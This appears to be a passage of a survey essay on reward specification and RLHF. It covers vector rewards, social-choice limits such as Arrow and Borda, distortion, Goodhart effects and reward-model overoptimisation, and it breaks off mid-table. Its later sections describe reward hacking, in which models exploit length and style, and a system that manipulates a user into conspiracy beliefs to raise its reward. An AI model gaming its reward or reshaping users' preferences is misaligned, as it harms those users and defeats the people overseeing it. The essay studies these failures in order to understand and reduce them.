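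The other kind of goal, which they call modal, concerns what is possible and not just what happens. Their example is instructing a robot to always be able to return to where it started. The robot never has to go back, so the instruction doesn't describe anything it does.

People can value having a choice as well as what they choose. A monk who stays in his monastery by choice may spend his days the same way as one who stays because the door is locked. Amartya Sen similarly distinguished fasting from starving, because a person who fasts could eat. A reward based only on what the two monks do would be the same for both, even if both care about being free to leave.

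For any one environment that the designer fully understands, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly. To write one for the robot, the designer would have to list every state from which the robot can't return. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward works in every environment, unless the goal never really depended on what was possible. A developer could handle one monastery by adding "the door is locked" to the state description, but an assistant that has to respect people's freedom in unfamiliar places would need a way to work out which options they have.

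### One reward or several?

Silver and colleagues recognise that agents have several concerns, but say that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regard problems with multiple objectives as special cases, and say that methods designed for them don't usually generalise. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, respond that the single reward is the special case, because a list of rewards can have just one entry. They recommend vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each concern.

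They argue that vectors can lead to compromises that no set of weights would produce, and that they make it easier to adjust when a person's priorities change. A system that has learned how each option affects a man's work and his family can adjust on the day his first child is born. One that has learned only the combined score may have to start again. A vector also makes decisions easier to explain, since people can see what the system gave up and for what. A system can also detect an unfamiliar trade-off and refer it to a person. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose software has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The software could shut the line down until a person decides.

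Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology against using a single reward. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours, and the brain values food more when the body needs it. This is less of a problem for a single reward, because the state can include how hungry the animal is. The homeostatic model of reward already combines many bodily needs into one number this way.

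Bowling and colleagues argue more generally that richer states or a record of the past can handle many of the hard cases. That works for the reminders, for caution about risk and for a love of variety. However, the developer has to know which facts about the past matter, and the number of possible pasts grows quickly. Two reminders a day, each a call or a text, can produce about 10^18 different sequences in a month. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a realistic target for learning. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened, the claim that rewards add up also rules out very little, because any utility can be split into rewards for each step.

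Markov rewards have remained the standard largely because they are easy to compute with. Abel and Ho point out that they fit the efficient algorithms the field already uses for planning and learning.

A vector of rewards can express more than a single number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, some multidimensional Markov reward picks out exactly that set. In the reminder problem, let one reward be +1 for a call in the morning and −1 for a call in the evening, and let a second reward be the reverse. Always calling and always texting both total 0 on each reward, while calling at one time and texting at the other totals −1 on one of them. Requiring both totals to be at least 0 therefore allows exactly the two acceptable policies.

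Other ways of specifying goals also have gaps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares Markov rewards with average reward over unlimited time and with temporal logic, which uses rules such as "eventually reach the goal and never touch the lava". Each of the three is unable to express some ranking of policies that the other two can express.

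### Limits instead of weights

The most recent objections are more about limits than about how many needs there are. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that an animal with many needs could still have a single reward, but they think the form of those needs causes the problem. Body temperature has lethal limits, so an animal has to keep it within a range rather than maximise it. A goal such as gathering food while keeping danger below a set level can violate the independence axiom.

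Suppose the runner wants to get as fit as possible while keeping his average risk of injury at or below 10%:

| Plan | Fitness gained | Risk of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate training | 5 | 10% |
| Hard training | 12 | 20% |
| Rest | 0 | 0% |

He prefers moderate to hard training because hard training exceeds the risk limit. If each is mixed with an even chance of rest, the moderate mixture gives an average of 2.5 points of fitness at a 5% risk, and the hard mixture gives 6 points at a 10% risk. Both are within the limit, so he now prefers the hard mixture. This reversal violates independence, which requires his preference to stay the same when both options are mixed with the same alternative.

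A weighted penalty for risk can't reproduce his preferences either. Moderate training scores higher than hard training only if the penalty per percentage point of risk is more than 0.7 points of fitness, and higher than rest only if the penalty is less than 0.5. Both can't be true, so moderate training is another compromise that no weighting ranks first.

The example also raises a doubt about the goal itself. If the coin comes up "hard", the runner will face a 20% risk, even though the average was 10% before the flip. A person who cares about the limit probably wants it to hold for whichever plan they end up following. Such a limit removes the reversal, because a coin flip that might lead to hard training is as unacceptable as hard training. The limit still violates continuity, because no amount of fitness makes up for breaking it. Many people think of rights this way, as limits on what anybody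 may do to a person for the sake of other benefits.

Hamidi and Deacon also object that evolution has no complete ranking of its results, because there is no fact about whether grass is better than grasshoppers. That may be true, but it provides little evidence about whether one person can rank their own options.

*MC-CPO* (2026) compares limits and weights in a simulated tutoring system with 25 concepts to teach and no real students. A version with explicit limits stayed within all of them in 8 of 10 runs, and in the other two it slightly exceeded the limit on how demanding lessons could be. Versions that subtracted a weighted penalty from the reward never met any limit, and their results were the same for every weight from 0.05 to 5. A hundredfold increase in a penalty would normally change something, so this suggests that the penalty wasn't influencing what the system learned. If so, the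 experiment is only weak evidence against weights in general.

### Leaving the weighing until the moment of choice

A developer can also keep the concerns separate during training and combine them only when somebody has to choose. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses when this is worthwhile. Suppose a writing assistant can give a kind reply, which scores 10 for kindness and 0 for frankness, or a frank reply, which scores 0 for kindness and 10 for frankness. Its developer trains it with a weight of 0.7 on kindness and 0.3 on frankness. If the training is strong enough, the assistant will almost always give the kind reply, which is worth 7 by those weights. For a user with the opposite weights, the kind reply is worth only 3, while the frank one would have been worth 7.

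Gans proves that strong training on one set of weights does worse on average than choosing a reply once the user's weights are known, whenever users' weights can differ from the training weights enough to change which reply is best. If everybody wants the same thing and the reward measures it correctly, training on one set of weights improves the results.

The comparison somewhat favours the separate approach, because it assumes the system knows each user's weights and can always find the best reply for them. Generating and comparing many replies takes time and computing power. The theorem also uses only weighted sums, so it wouldn't help the man get his compromise between work and family. But if the system keeps the scores separate until he chooses, he can apply a different rule to them or choose without one.

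People also have to be able to use what the system gives them. Gans cites a study in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system and often overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements. Gans shows that when information is hard to process, people can be better off with a system that does the weighing for them, even though it discards some information. A simpler display may help them as much without that loss.

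How much to leave open therefore depends on the decision. Hardly anyone wants to set priorities before every reply from a chatbot, and a fixed weighting will do little harm if the user can ask again. But the woman choosing between law and music decides once, and if Raz or Chang is right, she has no weights for a system to discover beforehand. An assistant could tell her what each career would be like, but if it scored one above the other, it would be attributing to her a preference she doesn't have.

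## Can one number represent many people?

In RLHF, one reward model usually represents everyone who gave feedback. Even if each person could rank every answer consistently, the group might have no consistent ranking.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose three annotators rank three answers to a prompt. One ranks them ABC from best to worst, another BCA and the last CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever answer a developer picks, two annotators would prefer the same other answer. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in the 1780s.

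No set of scores can reproduce these votes. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-to-one split means a difference of 0.69 between two scores. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, which would put A 2.08 above itself. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, just as it would if none of the annotators cared which answer they got.

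The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- it works whatever rankings people have;
- it always produces a group ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle;
- if everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees;
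- no single person's preferences always decide the result;
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Reward learning always produces a ranking, because numbers have an order. It works with any set of comparisons and doesn't single out one annotator. If every answer can have its own score, it also ranks one answer above another when every annotator prefers it. It must therefore violate the last condition, which Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

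Real reward models can also fail on unanimity. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of their features may rank the answer everyone prefers below the alternative. The same weights have to fit every comparison, so many other comparisons can outweigh a unanimous one. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

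Cycles may be fairly weak in practice. When Xing tested votes from Chatbot Arena, scores could reproduce all but a small part of the pattern. But *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) argues that the cycles a reward model encounters also depend on how finely it distinguishes between answers. A reward model turns each answer into a list of features, called a representation, then computes a score from them. If A and C have identical features, they get the same score, so the model does not rank one above the other.

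Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error splits exactly into two parts. Averaged over pairs of answers,

avoidable error = KL(p ‖ p̃) + KL(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr)).

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and p is the true share of people who prefer one answer to the other. p̃ is that share after the model merges answers with the same features, and σ(Δr) is the share that the model's scores predict. The left-hand term measures the distinctions the model has lost, and the right-hand term measures disagreement that its scores can't reproduce. In the three-answer cycle, the error is 0.057 per pair whether the model merges A and C or separates all three answers. It comes entirely from lost distinctions in the first case and entirely from the cycle in the second.

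In tests on people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, richer representations reduced the error from lost distinctions but increased the error from disagreement. The total error was often lowest for a medium-sized representation. Richer representations need not do worse, because a model could ignore the extra features and fit the data as well as before. The increase probably comes from how the researchers fitted the scores. More importantly, a larger reward model can remove the error from lost distinctions but not the error from cycles.

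### Reward learning as a vote

Annotators often disagree because of factors that aren't part of the reward model's input, such as their incomes or the instructions they followed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call these factors "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that ordinary preference learning then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer.

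Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the argument. The best-fitting scores must predict each answer's average win rate correctly, since otherwise raising or lowering a score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must put the answers in the same order as their win rates.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers ABC and 40% rank them BAC. A beats B with 60% of people and C with everyone, for an average of 80%. B's average is 70%, so A gets the highest score. Now suppose the minority moves C above A, ranking the answers BCA. A's average falls to 60% while B's stays at 70%, so B wins. Reward learning therefore breaks Arrow's independence condition, because B overtakes A even though nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

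The economist Eric Maskin thinks Arrow's condition is too strict. Maskin (2024) argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that when people place C between B and A, they probably prefer B to A by a wider margin than if C came last, and that a group ranking should be able to use that evidence. Maskin's weaker condition lets the ranking of two options depend on how many others each person places between them. Only the Borda count satisfies both this condition and several others that nearly all voting rules meet. Maskin's proof treats the voters as a continuum, and Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extend it to a finite number of voters in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*.

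This defence works less well for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer. The defence assumes that nothing distinguishes the options in advance, but C might be a reworded copy of B that everybody finds slightly worse. The majority would then rank the answers A, B, C and the minority B, C, A, and B would win because somebody added a copy of it. C's position would not show how strongly anyone feels. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer must then decide how similar two answers have to be to count as neighbours.

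People can also exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the minority actually ranks the answers B, A, C, it can make B win by claiming to prefer C to A. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who want to influence a model have an incentive to do this.

### Strong and weak preferences

Suppose the 60% who prefer A each gain 1 from it, and the 40% who prefer B each gain 10. Neither group gains anything from the other answer. If people always choose what is better for them, A wins by 60 to 40. But A's average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and B's is 0.4 × 10 = 4.0.

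Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. The majority benefits slightly, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford to go. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no algorithm can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also caution that favouring whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

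Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one score. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a variance σ², and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution warns the developer that people may disagree about an answer for reasons the model can't see.

Researchers tested reward models that learn a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. In the training data, some people had chosen the more helpful of two replies and others the less harmful one, but the models had no information about which instruction each person had followed. Given prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one 25% of the time. A model that learned distributions did so 32% of the time when it used average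 scores. Using a score near the bottom of each distribution instead reduced the figure to 13%, and the model was still about as good as the ordinary one at recognising helpful replies.

This kind of caution suits harmful replies, where one serious objection should count for a lot, but it wouldn't solve the Pell Grant problem. The distributions also come from comparisons, so they can show that students disagree about the grant but not how much the poorer students would gain from hearing about it.

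### Can anyone compare two people's welfare?

The judgement that B is better assumes that a gain of 10 for one person is ten times as large as a gain of 1 for another. Preferences can't establish this, because rescaling one person's utilities leaves that person's preferences unchanged. If we multiply the majority's numbers by 10, A's average rises to 6.0 and B's stays at 4.0, but everybody would still make the same choices.

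In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that observation could not show which scale is right. We can test whether people prefer B to A by letting them choose, but no similar test shows whether they gain more from B than somebody else gains from A. Arrow agreed, writing that it seems to "make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to include the strength of each person's preferences, and showed that this doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless we can also compare those strengths between people.

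John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from 1955, seems to bring addition back. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so do the group's. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

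The reason is that a coin flip between two outcomes gives each person the average of their utilities for those outcomes, and it must also give the group the average of its utilities for them. Only a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant preserves averages this way.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling one person's utilities and halving that person's weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so somebody still has to decide how much each person's scale counts. Maskin notes another common criticism, that attitudes to risk differ from strength of preference. A cautious person and a bold one might enjoy a holiday equally but accept different gambles to get it.

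Other critics doubt that a group's preferences should satisfy the axioms. In 1967, Peter Diamond objected on grounds of fairness. If two patients would benefit equally from the only available kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving it to one of them, but both procedures get the same weighted sum. A sum also doesn't reflect inequality. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, is higher for the first (2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3).

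The main reply to Robbins is that people compare welfare all the time, as when a nurse treats a broken leg before a bruise. Harsanyi thought we do this by imagining ourselves in the other person's position, with their tastes, and that it works because human minds are similar. A rough comparison is often good enough. In the example, B has the higher average unless one unit of gain to the majority is worth more than about 6.7 units to the minority.

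Another suggestion is to put everyone on the same scale, with 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. A would then win by 0.6 to 0.4. But this assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is hard to believe of rich and poor students deciding whether to read about a grant.

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons weighs those people against each other, even if its designers try to avoid doing so. If every comparison counts once, a mild preference has as much influence as a desperate need, and somebody who makes a hundred comparisons has a hundred times the influence of somebody who makes one.

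### How much welfare can comparisons lose?

Comparisons contain some information about strength of preference, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose everybody in the example follows the noisy-choice formula with β equal to 1. The majority, with only 1 at stake, would choose A 73% of the time. The minority would almost always choose B, so B would get 56% of all choices and win. If people chose more consistently, A would win again.

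Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much welfare a developer could lose by learning from such choices. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the benefit they could have had. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 on a scale that is comparable between people. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

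(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For RLHF, they prove that distortion is at most the square of this figure, as long as nothing limits how far training can change the model:

| β | How often a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

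The possible loss is greater when people choose more consistently, because their choices then reveal less about how much they care.

A small example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 5, and suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so the special answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others, but it is almost impossible to identify from the comparisons.

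Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β under the usual limit on how far training can move the model. The reward model may fit the pairs annotators compared most often but be badly wrong about the answers the language model can give.

The researchers constructed these worst cases, so they don't show how much human welfare today's chatbots lose. They do show that adding annotators is not enough if each makes only one comparison. Asking each person for more comparisons could help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator reveal the types of people and how common each type is. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

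### Who gives the feedback?

All of this assumes that the people who give feedback are the people whose welfare matters. In the Pell Grant example, most of the customers who answered the question were not the students who needed the grant. Annotators whom a developer pays to compare replies are giving their own opinions of replies to other people's questions, and they may never use the chatbot for anything that matters to them.

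Chatbots also affect people who are neither annotators nor users. Someone whose partner asks a chatbot about their quarrel cannot rate the reply, and neither can a neighbour whom a chatbot wrongly describes as a spy. If a reply benefits the user by 1 and harms the user's sister by 3, the total effect is −2, but a rating that accurately measured the user's benefit would be positive. In Harsanyi's formula, relying on feedback alone amounts to giving a weight of zero to everyone who provides none.

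Developers can ask annotators to take other people into account, as with the comparisons that favoured the less harmful reply. This gives outsiders some protection, and it may be the only practical way to consider people whom nobody can contact. But the signal then contains an annotator's guess about the sister, not information from her. Mixing these judgements with ratings of helpfulness also adds hidden context, because the same preference can mean "this helped me" or "this would hurt fewer people".

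### Separate models, personal models and votes

When people want different things, a system can often give them different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, trained one system that takes account of the groups a user belongs to, such as an age group or parents. They tested it with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. In the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.08 with this system, 1.28 with a method that served everyone the same mix of coffees, and 1.12 with a coffee chosen at random. The shared mix, learned from the whole population, raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than a random choice would have.

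Learning about each group separately takes more data and can intrude on privacy. To be as accurate for a group containing 1% of users as for one containing half of them, a system needs about 50 times as many comparisons in total. Ten overlapping groups could require 1,024 models, one for each combination, though the method from Brodkey and colleagues avoids this by learning all the groups together. The system also has to know who belongs to which group, and a student may not want to tell a chatbot about their family's income. People within a group can still disagree. The coffee study averaged ratings across people, so it relied on the kind of comparison between people that Robbins rejected.

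Even a developer who wants a single model benefits from knowing who the annotators are. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that the best single policy for a mixed population uses the average reward across types of user, which ordinary pooled comparisons don't reveal. They find that even minimal information about annotators improves results substantially.

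Personal models go further and estimate a reward for each user. Nobody makes enough comparisons to train a model alone, so these methods typically describe each person as a mixture of a few shared patterns and estimate the mixture from a handful of choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. It also does nothing for third parties. If two partners in a quarrel each used a chatbot tuned to their own preferences, both might hear that they were right.

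Some decisions must be the same for everyone, such as whether a chatbot should explain how to make a dangerous poison. Voting-based methods suit these better. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to produce a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. In the three-annotator cycle, it would give A, B and C a third of the time each, so the disagreement affects the result instead of being hidden by equal scores. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, even when the model has to stay close to its starting point. But two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. Nash learning also can't recover information that the comparisons lack. If 60% of people reliably choose A, it gives A every time, however much the others would gain from B.

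*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking. In the 60–40 example, random dictatorship would choose B 40% of the time, for an average benefit of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 4.0 = 1.96. That beats the 0.6 from always choosing A, but the person picked might want an answer that everybody else would find dangerous.

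## What happens when a system optimises an incomplete signal, or changes the person who gives it?

A signal that leaves out part of a person's welfare can still be a good guide to their welfare as a whole, as long as nobody optimises the signal strongly. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes what happens otherwise: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

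Suppose a person divides 16 units of time between enjoyment, x, and sleep, y. Their welfare is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. An app plans the person's time, and its reward is √x because the person reports enjoyment but nobody records sleep.

| Enjoyment | Sleep | Reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 1.41 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.00 | 5.46 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
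| 12 | 4 | 3.46 | 5.46 |
| 14 | 2 | 3.74 | 5.16 |
| 16 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

A developer who studied people with up to 8 units of enjoyment would find that reward and welfare always rise together. That finding would be correct, but it would not cover the lower half of the table, which people rarely reach without an app's influence. Moving from an even split to maximum enjoyment raises the reward from 2.83 to 4.00 and lowers welfare from 5.66 to 4.00. About 70% of the welfare loss comes from losing the last two units of sleep, so an app that stopped at 12 units of enjoyment would do little harm.

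### When an omission becomes costly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the general case, in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but the reward depends on only some of them. More of any attribute makes the person better off, but resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The system keeps changing the world until its reward is as high as possible.

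Their example is a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The reward covers only the first two, which are easier to measure. In a simulation, total utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the reward covers.

They prove that, under two main conditions, optimising any fixed reward that omits an attribute will eventually push the person's utility below any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must, roughly, lead to something either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a compact set.) Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to reduce utility that far. Sleep can't fall below zero, so welfare in the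 table never drops below 4. If welfare were log x + log y instead, it would fall without limit as sleep approached zero.

The theorem holds for any optimisation method, but it doesn't show how soon the damage begins, so a weak system, or one that stops early, may do only good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to require the system to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Then, if the reward values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in reward is also a gain in utility. The app could fill idle time with enjoyment but couldn't take time from sleep. The table has no idle time, so the app could do nothing there, even for the person who has 2 units of enjoyment and would benefit from more. It is also hard to build a system that avoids changing many attributes when nobody has listed them.

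The other remedy is to let the person revise the reward at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing in the worst case, because a system might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the person could react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which sacrifices omitted attributes only as much as it must to increase its reward. The person can then reward whatever they currently need most and change the reward as their needs change. For example, someone with 2 units of enjoyment would reward enjoyment, then stop the app at 8.

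Each round is an improvement if the system works slowly enough for the person to keep up and doesn't interfere with the revisions. Under further assumptions, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. But the person has to notice what the reward omits, and someone who has slept badly for months may blame their tiredness on something else.

### How much would a safe reward have to specify?

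Optimisation can magnify errors other than omissions. In their work on treating means as ends, Marklund and colleagues showed that a reward that slightly overvalues a means can produce the worst possible behaviour. In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a reward must contain for a very capable system to pursue it safely. They consider "consequentialist" rewards, which depend only on outcomes and not on how the system brings them about.

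One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is a robot with an untrained network, which will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second is an extremely capable robot that maximises a random reward and might rearrange the whole world to do so. A result is catastrophic if it is worse than some threshold between the two.

Their main theorem says that a system can stay above the threshold only if

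I(true reward; given reward) ≥ (1 / p) × D(t ‖ b).

The left-hand side is the mutual information between what the designer wants and the reward the system receives. On the right, t is the safety threshold, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, and b is slightly above the average result of optimising an unrelated reward. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities t and b. p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome.

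For illustration, let t be 0.5 and b be 0.001, which makes D about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward must contain at least 4 million bits about what the designer wants. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so supplying those bits would take at least 4 million comparisons. If p is one in a billion, it would take at least 4 billion.

Marklund and colleagues think the requirement is far larger. For a coding agent that runs an energy grid, an outcome is the entire future history of prompts, data and logs. Describing one safe history might take terabytes, and the designer would need to describe millions or billions of them, because any particular one will probably be unattainable.

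The theorem depends on several conditions:

- the designer fixes the reward before the system learns about its environment;
- the system finds the plan that maximises that reward;
- which outcomes are attainable is unrelated to how good they are;
- knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other.

The last condition is the least realistic, since somebody who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups with equal rewards, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. The requirement is much smaller if a system can usually reach at least one history in which the lights stay on. They have proved that safe rewards are hard to specify in worlds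 of a certain kind, but we don't yet know whether human preferences make ours such a world.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a reward can contain, some reward will still do better than the harmless baseline if the system optimises it gently enough, unless the baseline policies are all equally good. The top half of the sleep table is a simple example. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, they suggest updating the reward as the system works. They also point out that developers usually freeze a model after training, so a deployed model isn't explicitly maximising any reward, and the theorem doesn't directly cover it.

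### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of replies labelled by the gold model, optimised against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

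The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. One method of optimisation was best-of-n, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the system picks from about 1,400 replies. With 60,000 to pick from, it falls to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

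Random error in the reward model can't fully explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the model's scores are the gold scores plus random noise, and both the gold scores and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A reply that scores 4 points above average would then have an expected gold score only 2 points above average, but higher-scoring replies would still tend to be better. For the gold score to fall, the reward model must make systematic errors on the unusual replies that optimisation finds. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, blame features such as length and style, which often accompany good answers and are easy to exaggerate. Their reward model, which relies on a small number of features and estimates its uncertainty, reduced the problem.

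Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early. It did not give a better gold score for the same amount of change, although Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might give a different result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds almost the same curve when developers train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

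More data helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far the language model may move. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling set by the data by only about 40%. It also follows that developers should relax the limit K only in proportion to the logarithm of M. Beyond that, further optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's errors. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the formula fitted the effect of M closely. With the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but growth was clearly much slower than √M.

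A reward model can also do better than another on a standard test and still be worse to train on. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared two kinds of judge for short stories. One kind reasoned in writing before choosing the better story, and the other just answered. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, writers trained with the judges that just answered reached higher peak scores from the gold model.

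In one run, the rating of a writing model trained with a reasoning judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below that of a model whose judge had received no special training. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, so written reasoning may not be the cause, and a smaller check with another gold model was inconclusive. The result still gives developers a reason to test a reward model by training another model with it.

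It is less clear whether more capable language models over-optimise more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites research in which more capable agents often scored higher on a faulty reward and lower on the true one. It also cites a comparison in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. Gao and colleagues found little difference between the two sizes they tried. Collecting new feedback as the model changes helps, much as the theory of revised rewards suggests, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the gains diminish with each round.

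In most of these experiments, the "true" score comes from another model, so they measure how far a reward model's scores diverge from those of the model it imitates. If a person gave the "true" scores instead, a reward model that matched them perfectly would still reward flattery whenever that person liked being flattered.

### Changing the person

The people in these models have fixed preferences, but a system can also raise its reward by changing the person who gives the feedback. If it changes that person's mind, the approval it gets is sincere, unlike the false approval produced by taping down a button.

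*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to include the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, alongside the state of the world. An action can change both. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same event differently in different cognitive states.

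In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and would score the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

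Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for choosing which version of a person counts. Two other examples help show where the standards fail. In one, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. In the other, a reader enjoys each clickbait headline but gradually loses trust in the site.

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
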